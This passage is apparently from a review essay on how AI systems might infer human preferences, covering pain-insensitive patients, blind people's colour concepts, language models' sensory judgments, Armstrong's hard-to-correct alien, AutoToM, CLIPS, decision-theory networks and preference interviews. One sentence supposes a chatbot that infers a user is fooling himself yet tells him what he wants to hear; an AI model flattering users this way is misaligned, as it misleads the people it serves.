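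If the scrambled copy learns just as quickly, the agent's old knowledge was no use, and the researchers count the change as transformative. The agent had to learn practically from scratch when it was given three-dimensional vision, but it could build on what it already knew in the larger flat world. The researchers use "knowledge" to mean a policy for getting around, so the test fits Lewis's abilities better than Paul's question about values. Still, researchers could try the same comparison on language models by giving a camera to a model trained on ordinary text and to one trained on scrambled text. If the model trained on ordinary text learned to use the camera much faster, the difference would show how much reading had taught it about seeing.

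### People who have never felt pain

If people recognise pain in others by simulating it, those with congenital insensitivity to pain should find this hard, because they have never felt physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this with patients and a control group who felt pain normally. The study had only twelve patients, as the blogger Neurocritic (2006) notes in *Misery and Empathy*. None of them even grimaced at long pinpricks or at temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients took three tests of how they judged other people's pain.

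| What they judged | How the patients compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Written situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference |
| Facial expressions | Very similar |
| Videos of accidents, with no visible or audible reaction from the victim | Lower and more variable ratings |

The accidents included a skateboarder falling on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar. The patients gave these accidents lower ratings and found them less upsetting to watch.

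The patients knew that drilling a tooth hurts, presumably because people say so, and they knew what a person in pain looks like. But they had trouble estimating the pain of an unfamiliar event from the event alone. One possible explanation is egocentric error. A patient who imagines falling off a skateboard imagines something painless, and then has to correct for being unusual. Different patients might correct by different amounts, which would also explain why their ratings varied so much.

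Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also judged others to be in more pain, but the control group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't need to have felt pain to perceive it in others and empathize with them. But unless they are very empathic, people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others when nobody shows any emotion.

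Danziger and colleagues later scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen other people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that both groups had activity in the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions associated with pain. Many researchers had taken such activity as a sign that observers were running their own pain circuits. The patients had never felt pain, so Danziger and colleagues suggest that the activity instead reflects how upsetting the scene is.

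Even when someone's own injury causes activity in the brain's pain-related regions, that activity doesn't prove they are in pain. Radiology Business' *The 'pain matrix' may only be peripherally related to pain* describes a study of two people who couldn't feel pain and four who could. A stimulus that the four rated at 3.2 out of 10 on average produced normal activity in the pain-related regions of the other two. So activity in these regions is weak evidence that somebody watching an accident is simulating the victim's pain.

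People who do feel pain may still use simulation. In the scanning study, activity in the two regions rose with bodily arousal in the control group but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores were instead related to activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that the patients may have relied on more deliberate reasoning, or that their brains may have developed unusually. It also reports that people who felt less pain under hypnosis had weaker brain responses to other people's pain. Perhaps most people use their own pain to understand other people's, and people who feel no pain learn to do so another way.

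This is only partly encouraging for machines. The patients had other unpleasant feelings, and Jarrett suggests that they may have used their experience of grief or rejection to understand physical pain. A language model may have no unpleasant feelings at all. The patients had also spent their lives around people who visibly reacted to pain. And judging how much a fall hurts is only part of judging what the person who fell would want. An injured athlete may care more about not missing the next competition.

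### Colour without sight

People born blind are a better comparison for a machine that learns about a sense from language. John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might suppose "yellow" meant their texture. Kim (2019) reviews evidence against this view. Even young blind children understand that someone can look without seeing, and blind adults agree with sighted adults about which verbs of seeing have similar meanings.

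*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and sighted people have quite similar understandings of why things have the colours they do. For example, the National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Many also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. People blind since early in life even share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found it weaker in them than in sighted people.

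But what blind people learn without sight has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when grouping them.

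The question about bears and cows may be hard because people seldom say which is bigger, since they can usually see for themselves. The fruit result is more relevant to the worry about importance, because the participants knew the colours but gave them no weight. Ignoring colour was sensible, since it doesn't help a blind person find a lemon, but it would be a mistake if they were arranging a bowl of fruit for a sighted friend. An assistant could make the same kind of mistake with Nadia's gloves if it knew they were bright orange but never considered that she might mind.

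### What language models know about the senses

Marjieh, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of things were in pitch, loudness, colour, taste, timbre or consonant sound. The models received the colours, for example, as computer colour codes. Their answers correlated significantly with people's in all six modalities. The colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel, and the pitch judgements reproduced a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

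The researchers describe these results as a lower bound on how much language alone can teach about perception, because a better learner might get more out of the same text. This seems right, since a model's success shows that the information was in the text, while a failure could have come from the model's own limitations.

Another test asks how strongly people experience a concept through each of the senses. Thunder, for example, is mainly something we hear. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared ratings from several GPT models with human ones. Larger models came closer to people, but even the best differed from people significantly more than people differed from each other. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to handle text, images and sound together. This suggests that adding senses doesn't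 automatically make a model's judgements more human, though the two models differ in other ways and both are now old.

These tests measure what a model knows about how people perceive things, not what they want. A model can place lemons close to limes without knowing whether Omar would like either in his tea. No photograph shows how much wool itches, so pictures and sound will also help a model learn about some preferences more than others.

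### The alien who can't be corrected

A teacher can correct a learner who has the wrong idea about bears, but Stuart Armstrong worries about a learner who has the wrong idea about which human statements to believe. He imagines an alien, aAlice, who notices that people say one thing in public, when they are emotional, and another in private, when they are calm. Among her own species, the emotional public statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

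Alice finds plenty of evidence. People often praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their behaviour fits the praise. Some people even write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, and she takes this as a rare moment of honesty.

If you take her aside and calmly explain her mistake, you are making the kind of statement she ignores. She may even agree out of politeness, since she believes that calm agreement in private means nothing. If you shout it in public instead, other people contradict you, and you sound odd because you planned the outburst calmly beforehand. She then adds a rule to her theory that emotional speeches planned in private are insincere, which is true and makes her even harder to correct.

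Some readers replied that aAlice could test her theory by finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about and seeing whether their public or private statements about it are more often true. Armstrong answered that the psychologists who design such experiments already have roughly the same understanding of people as everybody else. This answer seems to dismiss the test too quickly when there is a fact to check. If a man admits in private that he ate the biscuits and denies it in public, aAlice can look in the tin, but she has no similar way to check whether he really admires his boss.

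One reader disagreed that calm private statements are closer to people's true preferences, because people also use excitement to say things they would otherwise hold back. So Alice may be partly right. Another reader suggested comparing her with a person trying to understand a close friend, or a stranger from another culture and generation. This would be a fairer standard than perfect understanding, since people misread each other too.

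Steven Byrnes wondered why the problem would arise with AI, since developers have to give a machine labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and these would presumably also teach it whether to trust a calm supervisor or an emotional one. If the developers instead built in a fixed model, such as Boltzmann rationality, and let the machine fit people to it, Byrnes would attribute the problem to that model. Armstrong agrees that a machine needs labels or assumptions, but his story is meant to show that it may need more of them than we expect, since aAlice treated every attempt to label her examples as further evidence for her theory.

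### Does a machine need human empathy?

Armstrong thinks people avoid aAlice's mistakes because they interpret one another with much the same mental machinery. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that this machinery also makes some explanations seem simpler than they are. Thor's anger once seemed a simple explanation for thunder, but an angry mind is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Similarly, we easily see a person as someone who wants good things and makes mistakes, because we can use our own minds to do it. A machine without this machinery might find it simpler to assume that people are fully rational. Armstrong says the machine could predict human behaviour perfectly and still hold this view, and that the view wouldn't be wrong.

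He therefore wants developers to build human empathy into the machine, so that it will separate wants from errors as people do. His critic Veedrac objected that an angry Thor is a bad explanation for lightning only until you see him in the sky throwing it, when it becomes the only reasonable one, and that people really do have minds. That is a good reason to think that people have feelings and wants, but aAlice knew that people had minds and still misread them.

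In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests that a machine could learn the assumptions people share and then apply them to anyone. People largely agree, for example, about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. Learning one person's values, by contrast, would tell the machine only about that person.

A commenter objected that this isn't an easier problem, because the way a person interprets others also has to be inferred from behaviour, so the impossibility theorem still applies. There is also a practical difficulty, because a machine that copies how I judge what you want will repeat my mistakes.

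Armstrong conceded that learning the assumptions is no easier than learning the preferences, but he didn't think either was hopeless. He proposed looking inside the brain for the models people make of situations and the labels of "better" and "worse" they attach to outcomes. The commenter preferred this approach to the others available, but predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do it within ten years.

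### Having the same thought as someone else

In *Gemini modeling*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) describes more exactly what we share with the people we understand. In one example, Alice usually has Cheerios for breakfast. One morning, she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices green bananas on the counter and goes to the cupboard for the Cheerios. She must have thought there were none left until she saw the bananas and realized Bob had been shopping.

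To explain this, you use the same thought that Alice has, "There are Cheerios in the cupboard", and it works in you as it does in her. You would go to the cupboard because of it if you wanted breakfast, and you would give it up if you found the shelf bare. By contrast, when you predict which way a tree will fall, you use a description of its shape and weight, not another instance of the tree. Benson-Tilsen calls it "gemini modeling", from the Latin for "twins", when you understand something by having another instance of it inside you.

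Sharing a thought with Alice is slightly different from simulating her. You can share her thought about the Cheerios even if your tastes and skills are nothing like hers, and you can imitate a silly friend by being sillier yourself without sharing any particular thought with him. But a thought needs suitable surroundings to work properly. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a human gene, which can't do its job in a machine that merely copies DNA but can do at least part of it in a mouse embryo, because the embryo supplies much of what the gene normally works with.

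It is hard to say whether a language model provides suitable surroundings for human thoughts. Benson-Tilsen calls a theorem-proving program a grey area. It can work out what follows from a statement, but the statement isn't connected to anything the program cares about. A language model can work out that Alice will open the cupboard if she believes there are Cheerios in it. If the model also acts as an agent, its own belief that a file is in a folder will affect what it does, much as Alice's belief affects what she does.

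Wants are probably harder to share than beliefs. Benson-Tilsen expects different minds to form similar thoughts when those thoughts are connected with truth. "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" is true or false for everybody, but a liking for Cheerios can't be checked in that way. Heal similarly distinguished reasoning from brute likes and dislikes. A machine could share Nadia's thought that gloves would keep her hands warm and still have only a description of what makes her want warm hands.

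Benson-Tilsen has used the idea to argue that people would find it hard to understand an AI system that thought very differently from them. They would know it only from its past behaviour, and what they had learned might not hold when its circumstances changed. By the same argument, a machine that had learned about people only from their behaviour might predict them well in ordinary life but fail when something new came along, such as a pill that halved the need for sleep. The worry is reasonable, but he gives no way to measure how fully a machine shares a thought, so it is hard to tell which machines the worry applies to.

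### Learning from human reports

The best reply to these worries is that language models learn from people. Unlike aAlice, they don't start with the assumptions of another species, and the text they learn from is full of people interpreting one another. In novels, letters and advice columns, people explain that someone didn't mean it or was only being polite, or that they themselves regretted the doughnut. So people have already written down many of the assumptions that Armstrong hoped to find in the brain.

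Models do seem to learn how people interpret each other, since GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices of candy almost exactly as people do. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the text helps only if developers assume that people's interpretations of each other are roughly right. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will use these interpretations when it acts. For example, a chatbot may correctly infer that a user is fooling himself and still tell him what he wants to hear.

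People also rarely write down what everyone can see, and they describe new experiences by comparing them with familiar ones. "It smells like dead rats" tells you a lot about durian if you have smelled something rotten. A model can connect the phrase only to other words, or to pictures and sounds. Marjieh and colleagues' results suggest that such connections can carry a surprising amount of information, but their experiments tested only how similar things seem to people, not how much people mind them.

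The patients who couldn't feel pain had heard other people describe it all their lives. They judged others' pain well from written descriptions and facial expressions, which is roughly how a chatbot learns about its users' pain. They did worse when they saw an accident and nobody reacted. A household robot would face the same problem if it saw an old man slip in the kitchen and get up without a word. Researchers could show a model similar clips of accidents without reactions and compare its pain ratings with those of people who feel pain. If the model's ratings were too low, it would probably be relying on winces and complaints, and it would be a poor judge of when a stoical person needed help.

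## What is gained by combining simulation, theory and asking?

The robot that saw an old man slip could ask whether he was hurt. He might say he was fine, and the robot would have to weigh his answer against the fall it had seen, which takes some theory of when people play down their injuries. Many recent systems mix methods like this. Some use a language model's broad knowledge of people to fill in a theory, and others use a theory to guide a network that imitates people. Asking also helps with facts, like Nadia's dislike of wool, that neither theory nor simulation is likely to reveal.

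### Weighing a language model's guesses

Baker and colleagues' food-truck model could infer only desires that its designers had listed. A language model can suggest what almost anybody might want, but it may draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a small theory for each new situation, and Bayesian inverse planning to reason back from actions and weigh the beliefs and desires that might explain them.

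One of their test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey gets in and damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM answers in five steps:

1. The language model lists what happened in the story, including what Kavya did.
2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question. Here they are what Kavya saw and what she believes.
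3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and drops the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates how probable each link is, such as how likely Kavya is to believe the roses are damaged if she didn't see the monkey. Bayes' rule combines the estimates.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or looks further back in the story, and repeats the calculation.

AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible answers. Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. Each hidden variable also has a small cost, which keeps the theory simple:

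utility = −entropy − cost.

The first attempt gives equal probability to Kavya believing the roses are fresh and believing they are damaged, so the utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the level AutoToM requires. AutoToM therefore adds her goal, a beautiful bouquet, and her action. Someone with that goal is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged. Suppose the language model estimates that Kavya is nine times as likely to use the roses if she thinks they are fresh. The probability that she thinks they are fresh then rises to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33, and AutoToM gives its answer.

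In AutoToM, the theory specifies which things depend on which, and simulation by imitation supplies the numbers. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o, the language model it uses, on its own. A version with hand-written theories did only slightly better, at 82.7 percent. The final version of the paper reports that AutoToM also beat large reasoning models and gave confidence estimates similar to people's.

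### Are the gains really about mindreading?

Of the five benchmarks, *MMToM-QA* is the most relevant to preferences. Someone searches a home for an object, and the system has to work out what they believe or what they are looking for. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on it in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, including their own, PIP-ToM. PIP-ToM adds a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, and infers that person's beliefs and goals only from that record.

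Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, suspected that theory of mind tests are hard mainly because models lose track of events. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a language model translates the story into a formal planning language. An ordinary program then works out where everything is after each action and who has seen it, and the language model answers from this record without any inverse planning.

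| System | Questions about beliefs (%) | Questions about goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 |

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, now needs little help with questions about beliefs. On questions about goals, however, it did no better than chance, which is 50% because each question offers two answers. Adding theory fixed this, though PDDL-Mind's score suggests that much of the improvement comes from better record-keeping.

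Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the mistakes PDDL-Mind still made on two benchmarks and found that in 27 of them the record was correct but the reasoning was wrong. In one of these, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The language model concluded that she was looking for chips. An inverse planner would conclude that she wasn't, because someone who wanted chips would probably have taken them.

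Language models alone are also improving on other tests. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores on a strict measure that requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. The best model in 2023 scored 12.3, while several recent ones score above 60. The post gives the human score as 87.5, but Yi and colleagues say that this is people's average on single questions and that people do noticeably worse on the strict measure.

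AutoToM removes the need for designers to list every possible desire in advance, but the language model still has to generate the right one. If the model never proposes that Nadia can't wear wool, Bayes' rule can't give that explanation any weight. AutoToM may then become confident in a wrong answer, because low entropy shows only that one of its guesses fits much better than the others. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant guesses, leaves out variables that matter, or misjudges probabilities when several guesses are similar.

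The language model's theory of people also affects the result. If that theory overstates how rational people are, AutoToM will make the same mistake about Omar's doughnut as the standard models did. A weak language model can also do worse inside AutoToM than alone. Liao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, scored 48.3 percent alone on a test about people interacting, but 37.8 percent inside AutoToM. PIP-ToM raised the same model's score to 85.1 percent, but it uses rules written for each type of question, so it may not do as well outside these benchmarks.

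### Following an ambiguous instruction

People often tell a machine only part of what they want. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that uses a person's actions to interpret her words. In the main test, a person and a robot are in a maze with four gems, some behind locked doors. The person walks a few steps and says, "Can you pass me the red key?", although there are three red keys.

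For each gem, CLIPS works out a plan in which the person and the robot both help to reach it. It assumes that the person follows her part of the plan with Boltzmann rationality, and that she mentions only a few important steps. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the exact words she used. One red key opens a door on the way to the yellow gem, in the direction she is walking. That key fits both her words and her movements, so the robot fetches it.

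CLIPS can act while the person's goal is still uncertain, because it chooses the action with the best expected outcome across the goals that remain possible. In one case, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, and there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. It also doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence of what she wants. If it did, a robot that had stood still might conclude that she must want something she can get without its help.

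Over 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants. CLIPS scored 0.55 when it used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only her actions, so the combination beat either source alone. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that saw an image of the maze, scored 0.29, hardly better than guessing. Newer models would probably do better, but that wouldn't affect the comparison between the full and partial versions of CLIPS.

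In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, and CLIPS brings three of each. An assistant that interpreted instructions literally, without considering her goal, took about one and a half times as long to finish.

With CLIPS, a single sentence can rule out goals that would take many actions to rule out from behaviour alone. But it still assumes that people plan sensibly and that the designers have listed every goal. Checking every combination of goal, plan and command is possible with four gems but would be far too slow for everything a person might want in a day. The robot also worked with a simulated person, who changed her plan if it didn't help as expected, while a real person might get annoyed instead.

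The more recent *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what the person would do under each possible goal and compare these predictions with what she did. The robot no longer has to compute an optimal plan for every goal, but it depends more heavily on how well the language model predicts people's behavior.

### Teaching a network a theory of choice

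A network that learns only from people's choices needs many examples. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) reduced the number needed by first training a network to copy the predictions of a psychological theory, then correcting it with data from real people.

The theory, called BEAST, predicts which of two gambles people will choose. It starts from each gamble's average payoff and adds four tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome and avoiding the option more likely to cause immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues generated roughly 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They trained the network first on these predictions, then on a much smaller set of human choices from a 2015 prediction competition, which had 60 pairs for training and 30 for testing.

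Error was measured as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble. The typical error was about 27 percentage points for an ordinary network trained only on human choices, 10 for BEAST alone and 7 for the network that had learned BEAST first. Learning the theory first made the network much more accurate, and training on human choices then corrected some of the theory's mistakes.

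This advantage shrinks as data accumulate. Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between 13,006 more pairs of gambles. With about a hundred pairs to learn from, the typical error was 13 points for a network that had started with the theory and 20 for one that hadn't. With over 10,000 pairs, both were off by 9.7 points. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that a theory's assumptions help most when there are too few examples to learn from. They add that networks often struggle in situations unlike the ones they trained on, so a theory may still be useful when data are plentiful. An assistant usually has few examples of any one person's choices, and many of them come from situations unlike the one it faces next.

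A Bayesian assistant, which updates its beliefs about a user after each choice, can teach a language model to infer preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models that recommend flights over several rounds and see the user's favourite at the end of each. One model had learned from the correct answers, and another from a Bayesian assistant that was still working out what the user liked. As the title indicates, learning from the assistant can teach a model to update its beliefs well but can't make up for poor beliefs.

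### Recovering a theory from choices

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built the theory into the structure of the network. They used people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. Liu and colleagues later used the same set to show that language models predict more rational choices than people make.

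Suppose you can either take nothing or toss a coin to win or lose $100. Both options are worth $0 on average, but most people take nothing. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, explains this by letting people treat both money and probabilities subjectively:

value of a gamble = Σ π(*p*) × *u*(*x*).

Here *x* is an outcome, *p* is its probability, *u* is how good or bad the outcome seems, and π is how much weight its probability gets. If losing $100 feels twice as bad as winning $100 feels good, and both get a weight of one half, the coin toss is worth 50 − 100 = −50. Psychologists had proposed many formulas for *u* and π. Peterson and colleagues kept the equation but let neural networks learn the two functions from the choices. They then relaxed the equation in stages to see which of its assumptions made its predictions less accurate.

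| Model | Predicted the more popular gamble (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned *u*, true probabilities | 81.4 |
| Learned *u* and π (prospect theory) | 82.3 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2 |
| Network with no theory | 84.8 |

The learned functions looked much like the ones psychologists had proposed but predicted choices better. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which prospect theory doesn't allow. The network without any theory could do this too, but it was hard to interpret and needed more data.

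The "mixture of theories" does nearly as well and is easier to understand. It has two versions of *u*, one that treats gains and losses equally and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two versions of π, one that uses true probabilities and one that exaggerates small ones. A network takes both gambles as input and sets how much to use each version, based mostly on the best and worst outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose it.

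Similar work has since gone beyond gambles. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to study over 2,400 two-player games. They also found that the networks predicted people's choices better than existing theories did, and that people's reasoning depended on the context.

These models partly fix the misspecification problem in inferring preferences, because the data can correct the theory. But predicting people's choices more accurately doesn't show which part of the prediction reflects a preference. The mixture contains two different values for the same $100 loss. Perhaps people want to weigh losses and gains equally and fear distorts their choices, or perhaps they really do mind losses more when the stakes are high. Peterson and colleagues were trying to predict choices, so they didn't have to decide which explanation is right, but an assistant investing somebody's savings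 would.

The models also mainly predict how a group will choose. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to fit individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, only slightly better than ordinary prospect theory's 0.063.

### Choosing a question

CLIPS can't ask the person which red key she means, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left this for future work. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) points out that the whole line of research from Bayesian goal inference to CLIPS resolves ambiguity only from actions and instructions it already has, without asking. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, couples predicted each other's opinions far better when they asked each other questions than when they tried to imagine those opinions, so a machine should probably ask too.

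It can use entropy to choose the question. For each possible answer, it works out how uncertain it would be afterwards, and then it averages over the answers:

expected gain = entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Nadia would most like gloves, and a 25 percent chance each for a scarf and a mug. The entropy is 1.04. If the assistant asks whether she would like gloves best and she says yes, no uncertainty remains. If she says no, the scarf and the mug are equally likely, with an entropy of 0.69. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.35 and the expected gain is 1.04 − 0.35 = 0.69. Asking whether she would like a mug best has an expected gain of only 0.56, because she will probably say no, and the assistant will still have to choose between gloves and a scarf.

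The question that removes the most uncertainty isn't always the most useful, though. If the assistant can ask only once, either question raises its chance of buying the right present from 50 to 75 percent. Asking about gloves first is better only if it can ask again, because it then needs fewer questions on average to be sure. A designer who cares about the present should calculate how much each answer would improve the choice, and weigh that against bothering Nadia or spoiling the surprise.

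Nadia may also give a polite answer. Suppose that when gloves aren't her first choice, there is a 40 percent chance she says they are. The expected gain from asking about gloves falls from 0.69 to 0.27, and a "yes" should raise the probability of gloves only to 71 percent. An assistant that takes her at her word will put it at 100 percent. An assistant that asks therefore needs a theory of how people answer instead of a theory of how they choose, and that theory can be wrong too.

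### Letting a language model conduct the interview

The calculation needs a list of possible preferences and answers. A language model can instead ask an open question and use whatever the person says. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues had a language model interview users about subjects such as what they liked to read and when they thought stealing was acceptable, then predict their judgements about new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions users wrote or examples they labelled. Users also said the interviews took less effort and raised things they hadn't thought of.

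*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines interviews with the entropy method. A language model identifies features that might matter to the user, a calculation picks the most informative question about them, and the language model phrases it. In trials with users, this worked better than earlier systems that used only a language model or only the calculation.

Interviews partly fix the failure that worried Armstrong in his story about the alien, because people can correct a system that has misunderstood them. They can also reveal brute likes and dislikes. But Li and colleagues point out that people don't have perfect insight into their own preferences, and an interviewer that treats every answer as accurate will repeat their mistakes. If a user makes the same mistake again in her later answers, researchers can't detect it by checking the system's predictions against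 those answers.

Questions can also influence the preferences they are supposed to measure. When an interview raises something the user hadn't thought of, it may help her notice what she cares about, or it may persuade her to care about something the language model treats as important. Answers also depend on when the assistant asks. Omar would ask for a salad at eight in the morning and a doughnut at the shop door. The assistant could ask him at both times, and then ask which answer to act on.

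Multiple-choice questions also leave out whatever the assistant hasn't considered. If it asks Nadia whether she would prefer grey wool gloves or blue ones, she may politely pick the blue even if she can't stand wool. The assistant would do better to ask whether there is anything she can't bear to wear.
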